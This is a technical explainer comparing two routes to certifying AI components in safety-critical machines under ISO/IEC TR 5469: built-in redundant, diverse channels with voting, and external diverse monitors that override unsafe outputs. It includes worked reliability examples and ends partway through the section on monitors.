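# Class I and Class II techniques for certifying AI components: built-in redundancy and diversity compared with external diverse monitors

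## What Class I and Class II mean

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly. Examples of such systems are a light curtain that stops a press when a hand reaches in and the shutdown system of a chemical plant. Engineers must show that these systems are dependable enough for the hazard, and they do so by following standards. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Railways, carmakers and machine builders have their own similar standards.

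These standards were developed for electrical hardware and hand-written software. They fit AI components badly because an AI component's behaviour comes from a trained model, usually a neural network, and nobody writes the rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Engineers who want to use an AI component in a hazardous machine have two broad routes to approval. On the built-in route, they make safety part of the component itself by using several channels that all perform its task (redundancy) but differ in data, model, sensor or development team so that they fail differently (diversity). On the monitor route, they accept that the component is imperfect and add an independent checker, called a diverse monitor, that overrides unsafe outputs.

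The labels "Class I" and "Class II" come from *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, which the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published on 8 January 2024. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The classes grade how far existing safety standards suffice for a piece of AI technology. They are not classes of techniques, although some of the literature attaches techniques to them.

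### Safety functions and integrity levels

TR 5469 takes its basic definitions from IEC 61508. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safety function brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. For example, it might cut the power to a robot arm when somebody steps into its cell. The ordinary controls that make the robot weld or lift are separate from the safety function. A trained model can be part of either, and much of what follows depends on which.

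IEC 61508 grades safety functions on a scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The more risk a function has to remove, the higher its level and the more dependable it must be. Each level has a numerical band. For a function that is rarely needed, the band gives the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the function fails when it is needed. For one that operates often or continuously, the band gives the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

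| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Multiplying the pfd by the rate of demands on the system gives the accident rate. If the pressure in a vessel reaches a dangerous level once a year and the shutdown system has a pfd of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, the vessel will rupture about 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years.

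AI components start far from meeting these figures. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) compares the failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour required of the most critical systems, roughly one dangerous failure in 114,000 years, with the 99% accuracy considered excellent in general AI work. A camera network that classifies ten images a second with 99% accuracy makes about 360 errors an hour. The comparison is crude, because most of these errors will be harmless and neighbouring images tend to share them. But even if only one error in a million were dangerous, the rate would still be about 36,000 times the highest that SIL 4 allows.

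### Why a trained network's errors are systematic

Safety standards distinguish two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures come from wear and physical chance, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a memory bit flips. Individual failures are unpredictable, but across many identical parts they occur at a fairly steady rate, so engineers can add up the rates and compare the sum with the SIL band. TR 5469, following IEC 61508, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", typically a programming error. The failure recurs whenever the same conditions do, even in a new unit of the same design. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors will remove it.

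Systematic failures have no natural rate, so IEC 61508 controls them mainly by recommending techniques for specifying, designing, coding and testing software. The recommendations grow stricter as the SIL rises. Some engineers would also accept statistical evidence from testing, but Peter Ladkin notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that such evidence remains controversial for safety-related software.

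A trained network's errors belong in the same category as programming errors. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed unless the developers let it keep learning. With fixed weights, the network gives the same answer for the same image every time. If it misses a wheelchair user because the training pictures contained nobody in a wheelchair, it will miss that user again in the same picture, and so will every copy in every machine of that type. The cause lies in development (a gap in the data, a wrong label, or a badly chosen training objective), and the fix is to change the data or the design and retrain the network.

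Yet the errors look random, and TR 5469 notes that the models are often deterministic while their outputs seem probabilistic. One reason is that engineers cannot tell from the weights which inputs will cause errors, and a change to an image too small for a person to notice can flip the answer. The other is that nobody controls the order in which inputs arrive. Let F be the set of inputs on which the finished network gives a dangerous answer, and P the probability distribution of the inputs that its surroundings produce. The error rate is P(F), the probability that an input falls in F. Training fixes F, but the error rate can still change because P depends on the site, the season and the camera.

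Suppose a network misses everybody in white overalls and nobody else. Its miss rate is 0.1% in a machine shop where one worker in a thousand wears white, but the same network misses almost everyone in a bakery where nearly all the workers do. A measured error rate therefore holds only for inputs like those in the test. TR 5469 attaches this condition to its advice on statistical evaluation. Testers can put a confidence interval on the maximum error for a given distribution of inputs, but not a hard upper bound, and the result depends on the test data resembling the data in use.

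There are two minor exceptions. Some implementations draw random numbers while they run, as Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues point out, but this is a design choice that developers can avoid. The chips that run any network also suffer random failures, as other chips do, and standards already deal with these.

### Three classes

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, assumes a written specification that engineers can follow through design and code to the tests. TR 5469 describes three problems that machine learning creates for this approach. First, the training data take the place of the specification, so there are no individual requirements to trace. Second, a team can verify each safety measure separately in ordinary software, but adding training images to address one hazard may change a network's behaviour on another. Third, tests provide much weaker evidence, because the structure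 of the program no longer corresponds to the structure of the problem.

The classes sort AI technology by how much these gaps matter for it.

- **Class I**: engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II**: existing standards cover the work only in part, but engineers can identify additional requirements, methods and techniques that secure the missing safety properties and achieve the necessary risk reduction.
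- **Class III**: existing standards do not suffice, and no known methods make up the difference.

TR 5469 divides the making of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human experts (which includes training), and processing inputs into outputs. To find out whether the additional methods exist, the developer lists the desirable properties for each stage, breaks them into topics, picks methods for each topic and sets acceptance criteria. For a person detector, an engineer might require that the training pictures represent the people who will enter the cell, break this down into posture, clothing and lighting, choose a way to measure the coverage of each, and set a threshold. The developer then combines all the criteria into one argument, which must agree with a risk criterion that is independent of the technology, such as "as low as reasonably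 practicable". If the argument holds, the technology is Class II.

Class I can include models that learn from data. The ordinary standards apply when engineers set a model's parameters by hand, as they can for a simple linear function. They may also apply when an algorithm derives the parameters from data, if engineers can then analyse and verify them. Neural networks are usually not Class I because their parameters are too many and too opaque to verify in this way. In principle, a network whose behaviour people could fully explain would be Class I.

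Parts of the same component can fall into different classes. TR 5469 gives the example of a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. Reviewers can examine the libraries under IEC 61508-3 like any other code, which makes them Class I. The trained model is more likely Class II or Class III. A certificate for the libraries, or for the engine that executes the network, is therefore not evidence that the network recognises people.

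TR 5469 describes Class III as reflecting the state of knowledge at the time of publication, so a new verification method could move a technology into Class II, and a new edition of a standard could move one into Class I.

### Usage levels

The second axis is how the technology is used. A network that controls an emergency stop needs more scrutiny than one that helps a programmer write test cases. TR 5469 distinguishes six usage levels and combines them with the classes in a grid that shows what kind of requirements apply.

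| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, which can take automated decisions with it | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing concepts plus a tailored set of requirements | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system without automated decisions, e.g. for diagnostics | As A1 | As A1 | As A1 |
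| B1 | Serves only during development; the resulting function can take automated decisions | As A1 | As A1 | As A1 |
| B2 | Serves only during development; no automated decisions | As A1 | As A1 | As A1 |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | As A1 | As A1 | As A1 |
| D | Stays outside the safety function and cannot affect it, thanks to segregation and control of its behaviour | Existing concepts | Existing concepts | Existing concepts |

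The bottom row, level D, matters most to a developer with a Class III network, because the class makes no difference there. The network may even keep learning in service, which the grid allows at no other level. In return, the developer must prove that the network is segregated. TR 5469 mentions doing this with a sandbox or a hypervisor, software that confines a program so that it cannot interfere with other programs. TR 5469's example for level C is a technique that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system.

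Developers can easily assign level D to AI that belongs at level C. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that forecasts how leaked hydrogen spreads, to help operators understand what is happening around them. Its developers put the AI at level D because an independent emergency shutdown runs on a conventional safety logic solver. But an overly optimistic forecast could delay the operators' response, so that the shutdown is needed more often. That would change the demand rate, which is the effect TR 5469 uses to illustrate level C. Whether this happens depends on the plant and its procedures, and a developer who claims level D should show that it does not.

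### Where the pairing of class and technique comes from

These definitions don't tie Class I to redundancy and diversity, or Class II to an external monitor. Those two associations are shorthand, and they have different histories.

The link between Class II and external monitors goes back to Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, who worked from a 2021 draft of TR 5469. They say a Class II solution cannot rely on standards alone but can rely on "compensation measures". Their example is the safety bag, another name for the diverse monitor, which checks at run time that each result of the AI component is safe. The safety bag becomes the safety function, and the component no longer has to comply with the safety standard. They cite a railway interlocking system from the 1980s that reached SIL 4, in which an optimisation program proposed the control decisions and a safety bag checked them. For Class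 I their example is formal verification, a mathematical proof before deployment that the component's outputs satisfy the safety rules. For conventional safety systems, they describe the choice as checking all combinations of input and output either offline by proof (Class I) or online by a safety bag (Class II).

The match is loose even in the survey. Its Class II entries also include an aircraft collision-avoidance network that relies on simulation and a language-processing tool for hazard analysis whose results a human expert checks. According to the survey, any sufficient compensation measure turns a Class III solution into a Class II one.

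The published text words Class II differently, calling for "complementary" requirements, methods and techniques for developing, designing, verifying and validating the desired safety properties. This reads most naturally as further work on the AI technology, which is somewhat different from compensating for a weak component from outside. The difference may simply reflect the draft.

The first half of the shorthand, Class I for built-in redundancy and diversity, has less support. The survey's own Class I example is proof, which works only for small networks; the survey mentions a method that verified one with 300 nodes. It discusses diverse redundancy as a complication in computing hardware, because diverse channels can give different answers when none of them is faulty, and does not assign it a class there. Presumably people associate redundancy and diversity with Class I because they are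 old, recognised techniques, so a component built with them seems to stay within the existing standards.

That reasoning would put monitors in Class I as well. IEC 61508-3 contains a list of techniques for software architecture (engineers know it as Table A.2), and TR 5469 goes through the list in an annex on Class I elements to see which items carry over to AI. Four neighbouring entries cover both routes:

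- a diverse monitor on the same computer as the function it watches
- a diverse monitor on a separate computer
- diverse redundancy, in which the channels implement the same safety requirements
- functionally diverse redundancy, in which they implement different ones

TR 5469 accepts these techniques for AI elements and comments on them together. According to the comment, the monitor may be a conventional mechanism or another AI technology, and several diverse networks may also solve the same problem and vote on the answer.

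The clause on architecture also treats both approaches equally. It lists three options: a conventional back-up that takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions, a supervisor that confines the AI component to a safe subset of actions, and several machine-learning channels with a voter. A note adds that developers may combine these or use one alone. The requirements for Class II come partly from this clause, so a developer with a Class II network may use either approach, and choosing the technique is a separate decision from assigning the class. A monitor arguably has more effect on the other axis, the usage level, because it can take over the safety function from the network.

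### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin criticizes TR 5469's underlying conception of an AI system, which is more basic than the classes. In the wording he quotes, a model holds knowledge, and an algorithm infers information from the model and further inputs, for example to make a prediction. He calls such a model an oracle. A theorem prover that consults a decision procedure for arithmetic fits the description well.

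Adaptive control does not fit the wording Ladkin criticises, in which the algorithm resembles a software library that existing methods can handle. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network inside the control loop, intended to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. The adaptive controller in such a loop sends no queries. It receives a predetermined set of quantities about the vehicle and its surroundings and issues commands to the actuators. Ladkin considers the difference between a prediction and an actuation command irreconcilable. A wrong command from an adaptive controller changes the vehicle's behaviour directly, so any safety function has to sit between the controller and the actuators. He concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately treat the functional safety of adaptive controllers.

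Part of this criticism no longer applies, because the passages Ladkin quotes differ from the published clause and seem to come from a draft. In the published version, the trained parameters hold the knowledge, and the model computes an output from the parameters and inputs. That description fits a control network well enough. Ladkin also grants that a prediction is only one example of an output. The published text also covers how to bound a controller whose equipment responds with a delay.

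Ladkin's point about feedback is harder to dismiss. According to a note in TR 5469, its three-stage diagram leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that are tightly bound into decision loops, which are the systems Ladkin has in mind. The F-15 system is also hard to place in the grid. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe two networks, one trained beforehand and one that learned in flight, each with its own safety monitor, and place the system at usage level C. But the published grid permits learning in service only at level D, for AI with no effect on safety, and it is hard to see how a network that helps to fly the aircraft could qualify.

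### The successor documents

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements, and it describes its classification scheme as an example. Ignoring the report can still be risky. Ladkin observes that courts and other outside bodies read such documents as the profession's view of how things should be, whatever their formal rank.

The successor to TR 5469 is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of technical specifications, which can contain requirements. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, collects examples of application. It had reached the committee draft stage, and the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A draft at that stage can still change substantially, including in how it treats the classes. The British standards catalogue still listed TR 5469 as current in August 2026.

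## The case for redundancy and diversity inside the AI component

Built-in redundancy and diversity are most appealing when the AI component has to recognise things. An engineer can write down the highest safe pressure for a boiler, but in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the functional safety standard for cars, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) ask "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" and suspect that no complete one exists. They suggest a partial rule, that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. This would filter out some false detections, but it cannot show that a detector has overlooked a child.

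Redundant channels avoid this problem. If two detectors process the same scene and only one reports a person, an engineer can tell that one of them is wrong without a definition of a person. Salay and colleagues recommend redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, because disagreement between them indicates a possible failure. They also think that better training data alone are unlikely to bring the error rate low enough at high integrity levels, since the space of possible images is too large for a training set to cover.

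With a third channel, the system can often correct the error and keep running. A checker that rejects a single network's output has no other answer to use, so it has to stop the machine or switch to a simpler mode. Stopping is usually safe for a press but may not be for a car on a motorway. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) lists both wrong outputs and a failure to produce any output among the hazards of a sign recogniser.

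Supporters can also point to the existing standards. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) assesses whether each software requirement in ISO 26262 still works for a trained model. The standard lists six mechanisms for detecting errors at run time. Range checks and control flow monitoring work as before. Plausibility checks, data error detection and external monitoring all need at least a partial specification and cover only what it covers. Diverse software design does not need one, and developers can vary both the kind of model and the training data.

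The standard also lists four mechanisms for handling errors, including independent parallel redundancy. Its recommendations depend on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D. It makes no recommendation for or against parallel redundancy at A and B, recommends it at C and strongly recommends it at D. Both analyses concern an edition that ISO replaced at the end of 2018. The drafters of that edition were thinking of programmed software, which has a full specification.

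### Two channels and three channels

In the simplest arrangement, called one-out-of-two, either of two channels can stop the machine. This masks a missed detection by one channel but passes on the false alarms of both. Requiring both channels to agree before the machine stops (two-out-of-two) masks a false alarm by one channel, but a missed detection by either prevents the stop. Two-out-of-three voting masks both kinds of error when only one channel is wrong, and if a channel breaks down completely, the other two can continue as a pair.

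Let m be the probability that a channel misses a person who is there. If channels fail independently, a one-out-of-two pair misses the person with probability m², and a two-out-of-three group with probability 3m² − 2m³. The same formulas work for false alarms, with the two-channel arrangements swapped. For channels that are wrong 1% of the time in each direction, the results are:

| Arrangement | Misses a person | Stops for nobody |
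|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| One-out-of-two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two-out-of-two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Independence is a generous assumption, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment on separately written programs contradicted.

Voting is more complicated when each channel draws boxes around many objects. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared three voting rules in a driving simulator. An affirmative vote keeps every object that any detector reports, a consensus vote keeps those that at least half of them report, and a unanimous vote keeps only those that all report. They scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the objects, locates them accurately and doesn't report objects that aren't there.

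The best single network scored 0.588, and four different networks with a consensus vote scored 0.609. Adding a fifth network, the weakest at 0.427, lowered the group's score to 0.559, below that of the best single network. A unanimous vote of all five scored 0.410. Nagao and Machida also calculate the range within which any voting rule must fall. The upper limit is the share of objects that at least one network gets right, because no vote can recover an error that all of them make. The lower limit is the share that all of them get right. For the five networks, these limits were 0.956 and 0.628, so the result depends heavily on the voting rule.

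### Averaging ensembles and N-version machine learning

A voter can also average the probabilities that the networks assign to each answer. Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95 to a person being present. With a threshold of one half, a majority vote reports no person, but the average is 0.62, so averaging reports one. Averaging therefore masks small errors by several members, but it also lets one very confident member overrule two others, and that member may be wrong. With 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the majority reports a person and the average (0.38) does not. Gao and colleagues warn that a network's probabilities may not reflect how often it is right.

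The members of an ensemble can be quite similar, as in *deep ensembles*, which train one architecture several times from different starting weights or on different parts of the data. N-version machine learning aims for greater differences. It is named after N-version programming, in which several teams write functionally equivalent programs with different designs. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes, for example, a neural network, a decision tree and a rule-based system for the same task, with a majority voter as a separate software module. The design is meant to mask learned errors, which identical copies of a model would share. The argument for it in clause 10.2.4 of the ISO/IEC report TR 5469 is that independently trained models are unlikely to fail on the same test cases.

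Gao and colleagues tested the idea on traffic signs with three image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They trained the networks separately but on the same pictures, so the diversity came only from the architectures. They graded each possible confusion by severity. For example, reading a 60 limit as 120 counted as severe, while taking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing did not count at all. They used half of the 12,630 test images to set the voting weights and the other half to measure the results.

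| System | Accuracy | Severe misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Average with safety weights | 98.40% | 11 |

The majority vote was less accurate than the best network alone. This may be partly because the experimenters used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest network, whenever all three disagreed. The weighted average did better on both measures, but it made six fewer severe misreadings in 6,315 images, so chance could account for a good part of that improvement.

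Gao and colleagues made each network's weight inversely proportional to its risk score, which is the sum of its misreadings weighted by severity. EfficientNetB0 received 0.573 and the other two 0.427 together. If the voter uses these weights to count votes instead of averaging probabilities, the other two can never outvote EfficientNetB0, and the three-channel system effectively has one channel. The published error counts for that variant (16 severe, 27 minor) almost match EfficientNetB0's own (17 and 27). Its published accuracy, 97.13%, is exactly one point lower, which looks like a misprint.

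### Repeating the same network

Some redundancy only repeats a computation. Clause 10.2.4 includes recomputing with triplication and voting, in which the hardware computes the same result three times and takes the majority. Designers can also run copies of the network on separate circuits and compare the outputs. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes Auto-Healer, a design that duplicates the network's computation on a reprogrammable chip and detects and repairs hardware errors with almost no added delay.

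These measures mask random hardware failures. If a memory bit flips during one of the three runs, a majority vote discards that run's result. A permanent circuit defect may corrupt all three runs in the same way, so repeating a computation on the same circuit protects against it less well than using separate circuits.

Running a network repeatedly or in identical copies does not correct an error it learned, because its weights are fixed and every run repeats the error. If a network fails to detect a worker in white overalls, three copies of it will all fail too, and voting among them will not catch the error. A supplier who advertises a "triple-redundant" AI component may have dealt thoroughly with hardware faults without addressing learned errors, which are usually the larger problem.

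Parallel channels also add computing and synchronisation work. The voter has to wait for the slowest channel. It also has to compare results that refer to the same moment, because a person walks more than ten centimetres in a tenth of a second.

### Different sensors

Fusing data from different sensors masks errors that arise before any network runs. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give the examples of lens flare, which distorts a camera picture, and manhole covers, which produce false radar reflections. Lens flare does not disturb radar, and a manhole cover does not look like a car to a camera, so a system that compares the two sensors can detect either error. With only two sensors, it may be unable to determine which one is wrong. Developers of automated vehicles commonly combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

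If each sensor has its own network and a voter compares the results, the channels differ in both sensor and learned weights. A single network that takes in the raw data from every sensor may well be more accurate, but no other channel can mask its learned errors.

Several sensors of the same kind add less. Nagao and Machida also ran one network on pictures from up to five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart across the front of the simulated car. The score under consensus voting fell from 0.522 with one camera to 0.374 with five. Much of the fall probably comes from the scoring, which used the central camera's view, because an object appears in a different place in a side camera's picture. The fall still suggests that the channels have to convert their results to common coordinates before a voter can compare them.

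### A worked example with three person detectors

A robot cell might, for example, have three detectors. Detectors A and B use the same camera, but different teams trained them on pictures from different factories. Detector C uses lidar. Ten times a second, each detector reports whether the nearest person is in the inner zone, where the robot must stop, in the outer zone, where it must slow down, or in neither. The voter is a short conventional program.

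A worker in white overalls walks into the inner zone. Detector A reports an empty cell because its training pictures contained nobody in white. B and C report the inner zone, so the vote is two to one and the robot stops. A will make the same error every time, but the voter masks it without a rule about overalls. The voter also records the disagreement, and the engineers can use the recorded picture to retrain A. If B's training data had the same gap, however, the two camera detectors would have outvoted the lidar's correct report, and the robot would have kept moving.

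Now suppose that A reports an empty cell, B the outer zone and C the inner zone. No answer has a majority, so the designer has to have chosen a rule in advance:

- **Take the median.** The median of the three answers is the outer zone, and the robot slows down. With three ordered answers the median always matches the majority when there is one, so this is a natural extension of the vote. It is dangerous if C is right.
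- **Take the most cautious answer.** The robot stops. This is safe in a robot cell but leads to more spurious trips.
- **Trust the channel with the best record.** Gao and colleagues suggest this for traffic signs, where having no answer is itself a hazard. It removes the benefit of redundancy in the cases where the channels differ most.
- **Give no answer.** A fallback takes over, and the function stops running.

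The voter can also lose a person whom two detectors have found. In Nagao and Machida's study, the detectors report boxes, and the voter treats two boxes as the same object if their overlap is at least half of the area they cover together. Two boxes of equal size, 60 centimetres wide and offset sideways by 25, overlap by 35 centimetres and together span 85, which gives 0.41, so the voter would count them as two objects with one vote each. If the third detector reports nothing, a two-out-of-three rule discards both.

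The built-in route still needs some specification of what is safe, because somebody has to decide how to settle disagreements and how closely two results must match. These decisions are much easier to write down than a definition of a person, and the voter that carries them out is ordinary software that existing standards cover.

### Where the diversity comes from

TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity to make systematic failures less likely, and clause 10.2.4 lists eight sources of diversity. The clause does not explain how each source would keep redundant parts from failing together, but the reasoning is fairly clear for most of them.

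| What differs | Failures it should separate | Example in a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Development teams | Mistaken assumptions and faults in the training code | One team scales the pictures wrongly, the other does not |
| Labelling rules | Errors built into the definition of a correct answer | One rule counts a person half hidden by a pillar, the other ignores them |
| Problem formulation | Weaknesses of one way of posing the task | One network draws boxes around people, another maps which parts of the floor are free |
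| Training data | Gaps in what the models have learned | Only one data set includes white overalls |
| Hardware | Chip faults and errors in a chip's software libraries | The channels run on processors from different makers |
| Sensors | Physical conditions that disturb one kind of measurement | Glare blinds the camera but not the lidar |
| Self-checks | Faults that one kind of diagnosis cannot find | One channel checks image quality, another compares its result with a physical model |
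| AI technology | Weaknesses common to one family of models | A neural network works next to a decision tree |

Varying the problem formulation may be the most useful kind of diversity for a perception task. A box detector can fail on someone in an unusual posture because it has learned what people look like. A network that maps the free floor only has to detect that something is there, without recognising it as a person.

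The other entries can be weaker than they look. Two teams that start from the same public image dataset or the same pre-trained network are less independent than their organisational separation suggests. TR 5469 notes that there are many metrics for diversity and leaves open whether they are suitable for selecting the members of an ensemble. For developers who rely on redundancy in a safety argument, it suggests an analytical argument that the networks have no common-cause failures, supported by verification, validation and simulation. This standard is hard to meet, because simulation can reveal a shared failure but can show the absence of one only in the situations simulated.

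### What Class I requires beyond redundancy

Redundancy and diversity do not make a neural network Class I. Class I status usually depends on parameters that engineers can analyse and verify. TR 5469 also mentions an indirect route, in which engineers extract what the parameters encode, validate it as engineering knowledge and use it to build further models. A voter helps with neither, because it provides no information about the weights in each channel. With three opaque networks of ten million weights each, a reviewer has thirty million weights to explain. The voter itself can be Class I while all the channels it compares are Class II or III.

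Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the usual checking is lost by counting which verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 remain usable, giving strongly recommended methods double weight. If a model has a specification but is not interpretable, about a quarter of the verification methods remain, but nearly all the testing methods do. If a model is interpretable but has no specification, about half of each remain. A neural network that detects pedestrians has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable structure.

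They also describe a partial remedy, which they call a gated architecture. A programmed rule handles the inputs it can classify with certainty, and the trained network receives only the rest. This reduces the share of decisions that depend on the network, and engineers can verify the rule in the ordinary way. The network is still as hard to verify as before, and it handles the difficult cases.

### Networks that engineers have verified

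Engineers have come closest to fully verifying a trained network's behaviour with small networks that have few inputs. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft whether to turn and how sharply. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) describes how researchers compressed the table into 45 neural networks that take up 2.4 megabytes. Each network has five inputs for the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, 300 internal nodes, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice.

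Testing cannot settle whether such a network is safe, because a test covers only a finite set of samples. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification method and tried it on ACAS Xu, notes that other inputs may produce wrong advice and possibly a collision. Verification covers a whole region of inputs at once. Each node passes on its input if the input is positive and gives zero otherwise, so fixing which nodes are on or off reduces the network to a linear formula. A solver can then check whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. In the worst case there are 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns to check, around 10⁹⁰, and the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Practical tools work because they can rule out most patterns early.

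Researchers use ten standard safety properties for ACAS Xu. According to *UR4NNV* (2024), each states that any input from a given region must produce an output in a safe region. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reports inputs that violate the seventh property on one of the networks and the eighth on another. This helps safety engineers because it exposes specific faults before anyone flies with the network.

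These guarantees vary a good deal in scope. An example in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) guarantees "clear of conflict" advice only for inputs within a distance of 0.28 from one particular input, which is a small part of the range. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* covers the whole range by adding a layer that rounds every input to a grid before it reaches the network. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, and a computer can run it on every one of them. Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat.

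A correct answer to each input does not prove that the aircraft will stay apart, because each piece of advice changes the situation in which the next one applies. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore calculates which positions the aircraft can reach if they follow the network's advice step by step. The method verified the safety of two open-source systems modelled on early versions of the real ones. The proof holds only if the pilot or autopilot responds as the model assumes. This family of networks is also not a settled example of Class I, since the survey by Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues places neural collision avoidance in Class II.

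Formal verification is mostly infeasible for networks that process camera images. A network with five inputs, each divided into 100 steps, has 10¹⁰ cases, which a computer can check. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible cases. Solvers avoid checking every case, and for image networks they can sometimes prove that small changes to a given image will not alter the output. TR 5469 describes scaling these guarantees to large networks as a remaining challenge. It also suggests splitting a network into modules, which might make verification computationally feasible.

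Even with faster solvers, engineers could not verify a perception network without a formal specification. Researchers could check the ACAS Xu networks against a table and a set of geometric conditions. To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, they would need a formal statement of which images contain one, and the lack of such a statement was the original reason to prefer redundant channels. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues likewise cite the difficulty of formalising all the safety rules and the size of the input space as reasons to doubt that proof will work for autonomous systems in general. Voting on the outputs of redundant channels needs no specification, so for now the built-in route can offer diverse channels for cameras but not the verified channels that Class I requires.

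## The case for an external diverse monitor

Engineers can often specify what is safe even when they cannot specify what is correct. Nobody can write down the best speed for a driverless truck at every moment in a busy warehouse, so a developer may train a network to choose it. But a short program can use the truck's speed, its brakes and its distance from the pallet ahead to calculate whether it can still stop in time.

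If the program can override the network, the safety argument depends on the program, its sensors and the brakes. Engineers can specify, analyse and test all of these under existing standards without explaining the network's weights. The developers can also retrain or replace the network without revising the safety argument, because the argument doesn't depend on how the network chooses a speed. With three voting networks, retraining one on new data may make its errors start to coincide with another's, so the team has to examine the diversity again.

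### Guarding the AI or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two ways to justify confidence in a system that contains AI. From the "trustworthiness" perspective, developers claim assurance for the AI component itself, based on how they trained, tuned, tested and restricted it. From the "dependability" perspective, they trust the component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, at least one of which is conventionally built and assured. Bloomfield and Rushby work mainly from the dependability perspective but see the two as ends of a spectrum, where a system's place depends on how much its safety argument relies on the AI.

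The main argument for an external diverse monitor is that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. When a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about one half. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour this way would take about 10⁹ hours, more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once. Aircraft makers can claim such rates because they also understand their designs in detail. If this understanding makes them 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more without one. Nobody understands a network with millions of weights that well, but engineers can understand a monitor of a few hundred lines of code.

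The strategy is older than machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby compare it to how engineers have included commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems. TR 5469 also favors an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on improving the AI.

The argument is strongest when the monitor needs no AI, either to perceive its surroundings or to act. Bloomfield and Rushby call systems with such a monitor "assuredly guarded". Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can determine the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, whatever the AI pilot does. Many robots can work inside a similar virtual cage.

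Designers can sometimes change the task so that a monitor does not have to rely on the network it is checking. An autonomous shuttle bus on a public road has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, and a monitor that takes the positions of pedestrians from the network will miss everyone the network misses. On its own isolated track, the shuttle does not need sophisticated perception.

### From observation to safe state

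A monitor begins each cycle by observing the AI component's inputs, outputs or internal state, or the machine itself. Inputs and internal states help show whether the network is likely to be wrong. The safety argument is simplest when the monitor measures the machine and its surroundings with its own sensors and reads the network's command.

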